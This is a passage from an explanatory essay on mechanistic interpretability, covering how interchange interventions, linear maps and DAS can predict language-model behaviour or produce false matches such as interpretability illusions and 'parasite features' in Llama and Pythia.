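The main evidence that causal variables help with such predictions comes from *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025). They tried to predict whether the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer an unfamiliar prompt correctly in each of five tasks: finding the indirect object, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions, following an instruction, and deciding whether an item's price lies between two bounds. For the last task, the proposed algorithm compares the price with each bound and combines the results.

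For each task, they used DAS on familiar prompts to find the part of the model that holds a variable of the algorithm. Then they altered the prompts in two ways that shouldn't affect how to solve the task, for example by giving prices in lira instead of dollars or by adding typos. Switching to lira lowered the model's accuracy only from 96% to 91%, but rephrasing the indirect-object sentences lowered it from 98% to 71%.

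Their most successful method, *counterfactual simulation*, turns interchange interventions into a forecast:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and record the state of the part that holds the variable.
2. Put that state into several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
3. Measure how reliably the model then gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

If it does so reliably, the method predicts that the model will get the new prompt right. Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's own confidence in its answer, and with a linear classifier that they trained to recognize correct answers from the state at the prompt's last position. Their score is the probability that a correct answer ranks above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Where a method had several versions, the table gives the best one:

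| Altered prompts | Counterfactual simulation | Model's confidence | Classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prices in another currency | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Indirect object, names from another language | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Facts, in another language | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.808 |
| Exam questions with distracting text | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
| Instruction, longer prompts | 0.860 | 0.931 | 0.830 |

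Counterfactual simulation ranked first in eight of the ten altered settings, and its average score was 13.84% higher than earlier methods'. On familiar price prompts, the classifier scored higher, 0.955 against 0.907. It lost this advantage when the prompts changed, presumably because it had relied on features that happened to correlate with correct answers in the familiar prompts.

Huang and colleagues also compared these forecasts with IIA. Variables with a higher IIA generally gave better forecasts, but this pattern did not hold when IIA was close to 100%. Some states in early layers had a high IIA and still predicted poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest preferring the representation that predicts better when two candidates have a similar IIA.

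The theorem shows why this kind of further test is needed, but they ran it only with linear maps and algorithms that earlier research already supported, not on false matches. We therefore know that a good match can help with prediction, but not that a wrong algorithm or a contrived map would do worse. One false map, for the untrained equality network, also worked on new objects.

### The case for linear maps

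Geiger and colleagues suggest that a match will support prediction if it uses states native to the way the system works, which gives them a reason to favor linear maps. Each unit in a network first takes a weighted sum of the units before it, so the next layer can read a variable in one step if it lies along a direction in the state space. A variable that only a complicated function can extract is of little use to the next layer. Neuroscientists similarly treat information that a linear map can read from brain activity as easy for other brain areas to use.

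Linear maps also can't do much computing of their own. If we treat D₁ and D₂ in the second circuit as ordinary units, the output depends only on whether D₂ is above a threshold. The argument about the third layer of the trained equality network then applies, so no linear map can exceed 75% for the algorithm with two comparisons. Allowing only linear maps therefore fits the intuition that the second circuit works differently.

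Some independent evidence links linear structure to algorithms. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six programs, four that sort and two that count, to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They turned each program into a transformer and produced 100 variants that run the same program with different architectures and weights. For any two networks, they tested whether each network's states resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network, after aligning the states with a linear transformation. The score is 1 if this comparison can't distinguish the two networks and 0 if it always can.

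Networks that ran the same program scored high. The four sorting programs averaged 0.43 among themselves but only 0.01 against the counting programs. Sun and Toneva also tried the method on language models that find the indirect object. Earlier researchers had found that Pythia models do this with a different circuit from GPT-2 models. The average score was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. So linear comparisons can detect differences between algorithms, even when all the networks do the task. But the method can only be used to check whether two networks share an algorithm, not to identify it.

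However, networks don't necessarily store their variables linearly. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks encode each symbol in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size, and no rotation can separate the two.

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT model on moves from the board game Othello and needed a non-linear classifier to read the state of the board from its activations. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that a linear classifier works if it classifies pieces as "my piece" and "my opponent's piece" instead of black and white. The representation had looked non-linear because researchers had tested for the wrong variable, and a more flexible map would have hidden this mistake.

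Geiger and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that they knew of no causal variable that a pretrained language model stores in a non-linear form. The circle of weekdays is not a counterexample, because it lies in a plane, and swapping the whole plane swaps the day. In November 2026, *Parasite Features* cited nine papers, three from that year, as growing evidence that the representations in models go beyond the linear hypothesis. But a linear map may still be able to swap a curved or multi-dimensional representation. *Parasite Features* mentions non-linear storage only as one possible explanation when a linear search finds the wrong thing.

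Linearity is therefore a reasonable working assumption for language models, though linear maps can also produce false matches. The assumption is more controversial for brains, where some neuroscientists consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive and others think they may be too restrictive. Geiger and colleagues expect that the right restriction may differ a good deal between brains and artificial networks. Sutter and colleagues advise researchers to decide case by case, and to use linear maps when they have reason to expect that the variables are linearly encoded.

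### Charging maps for their complexity

Instead of banning non-linear maps, we could make them pay for their complexity. Researchers tried several ways of doing this for probes.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks*, in which each word gets an arbitrary label and the same kind of probe is trained to predict it. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe can succeed only by memorizing them, so its score on the control task shows how much of its score on the real task might come from memory. Aryaman Arora and colleagues applied the idea to DAS in 2024. In 2020, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov measured *description length*, the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the network's states. A complicated probe makes the message longer. The same year, Tiago Pimentel and colleagues recommended reporting how accuracy changes with the probe's complexity,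 instead of picking one probe.

A control task detects maps that memorize but not maps that calculate, like the one for the untrained equality network. A reversible network of similar size would probably do badly on a million arbitrary answers, much as it did on the algorithm that copies the first object. It would then score near chance on the control task, so the false match would look like a real discovery.

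Description length has a similar weakness. A map that memorizes the yes-or-no results of all swaps for a thousand inputs and one variable needs almost a million bits, so any sensible penalty would exclude it. But the map for the second circuit needs only one comparison, between D₁ and D₂. A map that decodes the recurrent networks' code, in which size stands for position, would probably be longer, although the networks really use that code. A limit strict enough to reject the circuit's map would then also reject the map for the recurrent networks.

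Linear maps are not obviously simple. A rotation of the 768 coordinates in a BERT layer has 768 × 767 / 2 = 294,528 adjustable angles. By that measure, it is far more complex than a single comparison. We call it simple because it uses only weighted sums, but that assumes weighted sums are the right unit for measuring complexity.

Reporting how accuracy changes with map complexity avoids an arbitrary limit on complexity but doesn't show which maps are too complex. It is more useful for comparisons. For the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, maps with one or two layers were not enough before training but were enough at the end. In their networks with a built-in algorithm, the right algorithm reached 100% accuracy with linear maps, while the wrong one needed non-linear maps. Comparing rival algorithms on the same network, with maps of the same complexity, is more informative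 than checking whether one algorithm passes a fixed score. But if one algorithm scores higher with simple maps and another with complex ones, the comparison doesn't settle which is right.

All of these methods have the same problem. How complex a map needs to be depends on how the network stores its variables, which is part of what the researcher is trying to find out.

### Testing the measures themselves

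Another approach is to improve the measure of agreement between system and algorithm. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty such measures on ten simulated systems, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a transformer that sorts, and the MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s. Scientists or engineers agree on the correct high-level description of each system. Méloux and colleagues added incorrect descriptions and checked which measures could distinguish them from the correct ones. The causal measures did best, while measures that only compare outputs, or only check what information the internal states contain, were unreliable.

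They also introduced their own measure, *causal abstraction error* (CAE). It sets the algorithm's variables to values from their whole range, not just values from real runs, and can compare intermediate variables as well as outputs. It also randomly changes the parts of the system that have no counterpart in the algorithm. If those parts are correctly left out of the algorithm, changing them should make no difference.

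Six small test cases each contain an error that is invisible in ordinary runs. In the table, *x* is the input, *m* an intermediate variable and *y* the output:

| Error | IIA | CAE without changes to ignored parts | Full CAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An ignored resource affects the number of prey | missed | missed | caught |
| An ignored backup path also controls *y* | missed | missed | caught |
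| The algorithm computes *m* wrongly, and its next step compensates | missed | caught | caught |
| The algorithm has *m* causing *y*, but only *x* does | caught | caught | caught |
| The algorithm responds wrongly to a value of *m* that no input produces | caught | caught | caught |
| The algorithm has *x* causing *y* directly, but *m* does | missed | caught | caught |

The results for IIA are puzzling. Interchange interventions take their values from real runs, so they can't produce a value of *m* that no input produces, and they should miss the fifth error. They should catch the sixth, where the system computes *m* = 2*x* + 1 and *y* = 1.5*m* + 0.5, while the algorithm computes *y* = 3*x* + 2. If we copy *m* from a run with *x* = 1 into a run with *x* = 0, the system outputs 5 and the algorithm predicts 2. Ordinary interchange interventions should also catch two of the six errors, but a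 different two, the fourth and the sixth. The benchmark's version of IIA therefore seems to work differently from the one in DAS experiments.

The third case shows that part of CAE's strength comes from the benchmark fixing the translation in advance. The system computes *m* = 2*x* and then adds 3. The algorithm computes *m* = 3*x*, multiplies it by two thirds and then adds 3. CAE rejects the algorithm because *m* in the system must equal *m* in the algorithm. If we may multiply the system's *m* by 1.5 when we translate, the algorithm is correct.

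CAE thus judges a system, an algorithm and a map together, and Méloux and colleagues warn that a contrived map can still pass. Changing the ignored parts may not help against the map in the 2025 proof. Replacing the spare coordinate with one from another run only changes the base, and the proof already covers every base. Random values might expose the map, but they might also push the network into states where even a correct algorithm fails.

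About 30 interventions were enough to reliably detect most of the errors in the benchmark, but rare errors take more. If an error shows up in 1% of random interventions, we need about 300 interventions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Does the answer depend on who is asking?

If we choose between maps by how well they predict on new inputs, somebody has to choose those inputs. A map might work for prices in other currencies but fail on typos, and one researcher may care about the currencies while another cares about the typos. Geiger and colleagues accept this dependence on the researcher's interests for explanations, which they think should suit the goals and background knowledge of the people who use them.

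The researcher chooses the range of inputs, but the model's behavior on that range can still contradict the prediction and refute the proposed match. Two researchers who choose different ranges are making different claims, so they don't contradict each other. This resembles Curtis-Trudel's view that a system carries out an algorithm only relative to a labeling scheme, except that here successful predictions give a reason to prefer one scheme.

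Geiger and colleagues try to define implementation without reference to anyone's interests. On their view, a system implements an algorithm if some invertible re-description of the system matches the algorithm, and prediction matters only for whether the algorithm explains what the system does. The theorem therefore still applies in full to implementation, so saying that a network implements a particular algorithm for its task is uninformative unless researchers also state the range of inputs and the permitted maps.

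Prediction can't replace interventions either. On longer prompts in the instruction task, the model's confidence predicted whether its answer was correct better than the causal variable did, but a confidence score doesn't show how the model reaches its answer.

Chalmers needs an objective criterion, so it could not depend on which inputs somebody wants to predict. He could require correct predictions for every input the system might receive, but a simple algorithm that always gives the right answer would fail that test, because brains and trained networks make mistakes on some inputs.

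## Why linear maps can mislead too

A linear map can add and subtract, even though it can't compare two verdicts, and this is sometimes enough to make a network seem to use a variable that it doesn't use. Researchers began debating such cases in 2023, before anyone had proved that an unrestricted map can align a network with every algorithm for a task.

### A dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network that returns its input *x*. It has three hidden units:

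h₁ = *x*, h₂ = 0, h₃ = *x*, output = 2h₂ + h₃

The signal passes through h₃. The unit h₁ also copies the input, but the output does not depend on it, so it is *causally disconnected*. h₂ could change the output but is always 0, so it is *dormant*.

Now take the base 1 and the source 5, and swap along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The sum h₁ + h₂ is 1 in the base and 5 in the source. To raise it by 4 while moving only in this direction, we have to add 2 to each unit:

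| State | h₁, h₂, h₃ | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Source | 5, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Base with h₃ from the source | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Base with h₁ from the source | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Base with h₂ from the source | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Base with the joint direction from the source | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

Swapping h₁ or h₂ alone doesn't change the output, but swapping their joint direction works as well as swapping h₃. The joint swap works because h₁ differs between the inputs and h₂ affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an *interpretability illusion*.

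They then looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 small as it finds the indirect object. They used DAS to find a single direction for one variable, the order of the two names, in each of two places. The first was the MLP in layer 8, a part of the transformer block that expands the state from 768 numbers to 3,072 and then compresses it back to 768. The compression discards at least 2,304 dimensions, so there are many disconnected directions. The second place was the *residual stream*, the running total to which every part of the model adds its output.

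The table shows how much a swap reduces the model's preference for the correct name, as a percentage of the original preference in log-odds. If the reduction is more than 100%, the model on average prefers the other name, as the algorithm predicts.

| What they swapped | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
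| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from everything that follows, so Makelov and colleagues instead removed the part that doesn't affect three important attention heads, which made little difference. In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part that can't influence the output by itself, and swapping the whole state made the model slightly more confident of the right name. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the search doesn't need anything that this MLP has learned.

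### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Inputs also cause variation along directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful representation may lie partly in those directions. They apply the test to h₃ in the tiny network. The connected part of this direction is the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap that uses only this vector changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5. Under this test, h₃ also counts as an illusion, although Makelov and colleagues consider it the correct direction.

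The output of 1.8 comes from using the shortened vector without rescaling it. If we first restore its length to 1, so that the swap replaces everything along the direction (0, 2, 1), the state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so h₃ passes the test. But the joint direction of h₁ and h₂ also passes, because its connected part differs only in length. With shortened vectors both directions fail, so the test can't separate them in this network either way. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the compression keeps 768 dimensions instead of one.

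Makelov and colleagues concede in an appendix that h₃ looks like the real pathway in the tiny network only because of the choice of units. If we rotate the hidden layer so that the joint direction becomes an axis, the input travels to the output along that axis, and the other two axes are disconnected and dormant. They answer that the same rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix an MLP with the residual stream, and that the components of a transformer are meaningful units because they do different kinds of work. They also find it implausible that every MLP between two parts that exchange a variable helps carry it, although their argument predicts that a search will find a suitable direction in nearly all of them.

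Wu and colleagues have a stronger case against some of the experiments. After the swaps in the MLP, the model named the other person only 4.2% of the time, which they consider a null result. The log-odds measure can also make a small effect look large. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the swap roughly halves the log-odds without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to the same task, so changing one seldom changes the answer.

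In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues used trained directions to make a larger model, GPT-2 XL, complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". These directions also had no effect without their disconnected part. But they trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, a domain so narrow that, as Wu and colleagues point out, an algorithm that returns the source's answer would pass the test. The experiment on names doesn't have this problem because it used new names and sentence patterns for testing.

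The two sides were closer than their papers' titles suggest. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the paper by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). Both sides agree that DAS can find a direction that works through a normally inactive pathway, but they disagree about whether such a direction belongs in an explanation of the network.

### States that no input produces

The joint swap in the tiny network creates the state (3, 2, 1), although h₂ is 0 on every input. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Satchel Grant and colleagues call such states *divergent* and show that they are hard to avoid. Suppose a layer's normal states fill a disc of radius 1. If we take the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Exhaustive swapping creates states outside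 every shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. Grant and colleagues also found divergence in the states produced by all three common methods they measured, including Boundless DAS.

Divergence can be harmless. If later layers ignore the direction in which a state has strayed, the output is the same as without the change. It is *pernicious* if it activates a pathway that normal inputs leave idle. Their example is a network with four inputs and three ReLU units:

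k₁ = ReLU(0.75*a* + 0.25*b* + 0.5*d* − 0.5), k₂ = ReLU(*b* − 0.5), k₃ = ReLU(*a* + *b* − *c* − *d*)

The network assigns a state to class A if any of these units is active, and to class B otherwise. The intervention adds the difference between the average A state and the average B state, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5):

| State | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | k₁, k₂, k₃ | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First normal A | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
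| Second normal A | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | A |
| First normal B | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| Second normal B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| First B after the change | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | A |
| Second B after the change | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |

Both interventions succeed. The second works through k₁, as a normal A input does, but the first works only through k₃, which no normal input activates. Someone who looked only at the classes would conclude that the network normally tells A from B in this way.

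Such a state may also be classified differently from normal inputs when the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a context variable and a third class, C, to the network. The first altered state still counts as A while the variable is below 0.75 and becomes C above that value, but normal inputs become C only when the variable is at least 1. An experimenter who never tried values between 0.75 and 1 wouldn't notice the difference.

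Whether this matters depends on the claim being made. Slides for a talk on *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* distinguish finding "a" pathway that does something from finding "the" pathway that does it. The joint direction in the tiny network supports the first claim, since writing to it controls the output. It doesn't support the second, at least for anyone who takes the three units as given.

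Grant and colleagues' partial remedy is to train the map with an extra penalty that pulls each altered state towards the average of normal states in which the algorithm's variables have the intended values. In the experiment on the language model Alpaca, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering the IIA. On artificial data, maps trained with the penalty alone also worked better on classes they hadn't seen. Grant and colleagues warn that a hidden pathway may still be active even when divergence is smaller. A false match can even produce perfectly normal states.

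### A carry that nobody reads

In 2026, Denis Sutter, Qing Yao, Sasha Boguraev and colleagues described a broader class of false matches in *Parasite Features*. Each one needs two directions in a layer. A *discriminative direction* separates the inputs by some property, and a *steering direction* changes the output when we move the state along it. A linear map can join the two into a *parasite feature* even if the network never uses the first to set the second.

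Suppose a network that adds two-digit numbers has finished the addition by some layer. That layer holds the tens digit of the answer, *s*, which later layers output. It also holds a value, *u*, which is +1 if the ones digits produced a carry and −1 if they didn't. Later layers never use *u*.

The algorithm we look for adds the tens digits, keeps the carry as a separate variable and then adds it. This is wrong for the layer, because no addition remains to be done. But consider the map

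(*u*, *s*) → (*u*, *s* − 0.5*u*)

We match the first new coordinate to the carry, and swap it from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64:

| State | *u*, *s* | New coordinates | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base, 27 + 64 | 1, 9 | 1, 8.5 | 91 |
| Source, 18 + 11 | −1, 2 | −1, 2.5 | 29 |
| Base with *u* alone from the source | −1, 9 | −1, 9.5 | 91 |
| Base with the first new coordinate from the source | −1, 8 | −1, 8.5 | 81 |

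The last row is what the algorithm predicts for 27 + 64 without the carry. The swap in the other direction turns 29 into 39, which is also right. The second new coordinate is always the sum of the original tens digits plus 0.5, so the map has removed the carry from the finished answer. When we swap the mark and translate back, the new carry is added. The same trick worked on the circuit that stores its final answer, but the map there needed a comparison, while this one needs only subtraction.

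The altered state (−1, 8) is also the normal state for 70 + 11, so checking these two coordinates for divergence would find none. This case differs from the illusions of 2023, whose steering direction was dormant on normal inputs. The model may also use the discriminative direction for some other task, so that direction doesn't have to be disconnected from everything. Sutter, Yao and colleagues therefore treat the earlier illusions as a special case of parasite features.

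### When a linear map can join two directions

The paper proves that an invertible linear map can make this kind of match for a variable with two values if three conditions hold. All distances are from a suitable zero point:

- **Steerability.** There is a steering direction with a threshold *t*. The output is of one kind whenever the state lies more than *t* above zero in this direction, and of the other kind whenever it lies more than *t* below.
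- **Discrimination.** There is a discriminative direction in which inputs with the property lie more than *d* above zero, and inputs without it lie more than *d* below.
- **Sufficient separation.** The two directions are not parallel, and gap / spread > (max + *t*) / 2*d*.

In the inequality, "gap" is the smallest distance from any normal state to the nearer steering threshold, and "max" is the largest distance from zero to any normal state along the steering direction. "Spread" is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two inputs of the same class.

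The inequality comes from two requirements on the map. A swap takes the difference between source and base in the discriminative direction, multiplies it by some factor and moves the base by that amount in the steering direction. If source and base are in different classes, the difference is more than 2*d*, and the move must exceed max + *t* to guarantee that the base crosses to the other side. If they are in the same class, the difference is at most the spread, and the move must stay below the gap to keep the output unchanged. A suitable factor exists exactly when the inequality holds.

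For example, let *d* and *t* be 1, and let all normal states lie at 1.5 or −1.5 in the steering direction, so max is 1.5 and the gap is 0.5. If the spread is 0.2, the left side is 2.5 and the right side is 1.25, so a factor of 2 works. If the spread is 0.5, the left side falls to 1 and the condition fails.

These conditions don't require the network to connect the two directions. The proof does assume that the network already gives the algorithm's answers on unmodified inputs, because a swap within a class leaves the output unchanged whether or not it was correct. The addition example isn't strictly an instance of the theorem, because its output has many possible values and the theorem assumes two.

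Rotations have less freedom because they must read the difference and write the change along the same direction, and they can't amplify the difference. In the addition example, turning the axis by 45 degrees would give the right change if *u* were all that differed, but the swap also brings in half the difference between the two tens digits, so for the same base and source, *s* becomes 4.5 instead of 8. If *u* were +10 or −10, a turn of about 3 degrees would be enough, and *s* would become about 7.98, which later layers might well round to 8.

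A separate theorem for rotations therefore requires a larger difference between the classes:

*d* > max + *t*, and spread + steering spread < 2 × gap

Here "steering spread" is the largest difference along the steering direction between two inputs of the same class. In the numerical example, *d* is 1 but would have to exceed 2.5. The proof subtracts one direction from the other, which pushes the output to the wrong side under the paper's definitions. Adding the two directions repairs the proof under the same conditions.

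### Gender and verbs

The first case study uses an implausible algorithm that makes the verb singular after a masculine subject and plural after a feminine one, so "The man next to the counter" continues with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, doesn't follow this rule. It represents both gender and number, but gender doesn't determine verb number in English.

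Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 new pairs. They compared plain rotations with rotations followed by an invertible linear map of two coordinates, swapping one coordinate each time. The second kind of map let the subject's gender control the verb's number, most strongly in layer 4. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

This isn't a perfect match in the theorem's sense. The model continues both unmodified sentences with a singular verb, so the algorithm is already wrong about every feminine subject. No map can fix this when the base and source are the same sentence. The experiment instead measures how much a swap raises the odds of the predicted verb form, and the training treats "no change" as the right result when both subjects have the same gender.

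Results in other models varied. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best rotation multiplied the odds of the predicted form by about 8, and the best map of the second kind multiplied them by about 17. In GPT-2 Medium, both multiplied the odds by about 12, so a rotation alone produced a large false effect. The paper leaves open whether model size or something else explains the difference.

The second kind of map is also more flexible than the paper's description of it as only marginally more expressive than a rotation suggests. When swapping a single coordinate, these restricted maps can do everything that unrestricted invertible linear maps can. Such a swap involves only two directions, one for reading the coordinate and one for writing it. These always lie in a common plane, and the initial rotation can select that plane.

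### The carry in Llama

The second case study is more troubling because its algorithm is plausible. In a public benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, the proposed algorithm for adding two-digit numbers computes the sum of the ones digits, the sum of the tens digits and a carry. Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99% of these additions right, but researchers had failed to find the carry with rotations. Training the more flexible map on 34,400 pairs produced a match in layer 20 that worked on new problems. When the carry in 27 + 64 was replaced with the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, the model answered 81 instead of 91.

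Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested what else the same method would find. They trained maps to make the carry change the answer by each number from 1 to 9, instead of by 10. With a change of 3, for instance, removing the carry from 27 + 64 should give 88. No sensible method of addition works like this, yet every version reached an accuracy of at least 96.6%. A high score for a change of 10 is therefore very weak evidence that the model adds a carry at this point, though someone could easily have reported it as the discovery of a carry that rotations had missed. It remains possible that the version with 10 is true and the other nine depend on it.

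They found a similar effect in a task where the model judged whether sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" were positive or negative. A map made the judgment depend on whether the subject was food or entertainment, and swaps between the two kinds of subject made the predicted label 37 times more likely relative to the other label.

### Two diagnostics

To see how the matches work, Sutter, Yao and colleagues examined the plane formed by each map's two special coordinates. They moved a randomly chosen prompt to each point in this plane and recorded how the output changed.

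For the carry, the prompts formed two clusters along one diagonal, one with a carry and one without. Both clusters lay in a region where moving a prompt did not change the answer. The answer rose or fell by 10 only when a prompt was moved far enough along the other diagonal. The plane for gender and number looked much the same. In a comparison map trained on ordinary subject-verb number agreement, prompts with singular subjects lay where the output was singular and prompts with plural subjects lay where it was plural, so one direction could both separate the inputs and steer the output.

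The sweep is good evidence that, within the plane, the coordinate that separates the inputs has little effect of its own. The right angle between the diagonals is weaker evidence, because the maps can stretch one coordinate and change the angle, and parasite features don't require a right angle. The sweep also can't show what happens outside the plane. If the model has a second copy of the carry elsewhere, changing the first copy might have no effect even though the model normally uses both.

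The second diagnostic removes the plane. Llama's accuracy on the additions fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes from the same layer left an average accuracy of 99.12%, with a variation of 0.13 points over ten trials. The model can evidently add without this plane. But the paper cautions that language models can compensate for missing parts, so a small drop doesn't fully establish that the plane was unused. The drop is also somewhat larger than the variation among random planes, so the plane may play a minor role.

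This result also shows that Llama differs from the addition example, where removing *u* and *s* would destroy the tens digit. Removing the steering direction from Llama has little effect, so the model probably stores the tens digit somewhere else, and the direction may be closer to the dormant unit in the tiny network of 2023. The same test can't be applied to the unnatural agreement between gender and number, because the model doesn't perform that task.

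Even clearer measurements wouldn't settle whether the carry found in Llama is a parasite feature, because the definition requires the two directions to be "causally independent" and the paper uses this term informally. It offers two conditions, either of which should usually be sufficient. Either the directions represent unrelated things in the training data, or moving along the discriminative direction doesn't affect where the steering direction changes the output. Gender and verb number meet the first condition, but a carry and a tens digit don't, since a model that adds correctly may well use one to compute the other. Classifying the carry in Llama as a parasite therefore depends on the second condition, which the sweep tested in a single plane. Even if that carry is a parasite, Llama might still store a real one non-linearly.
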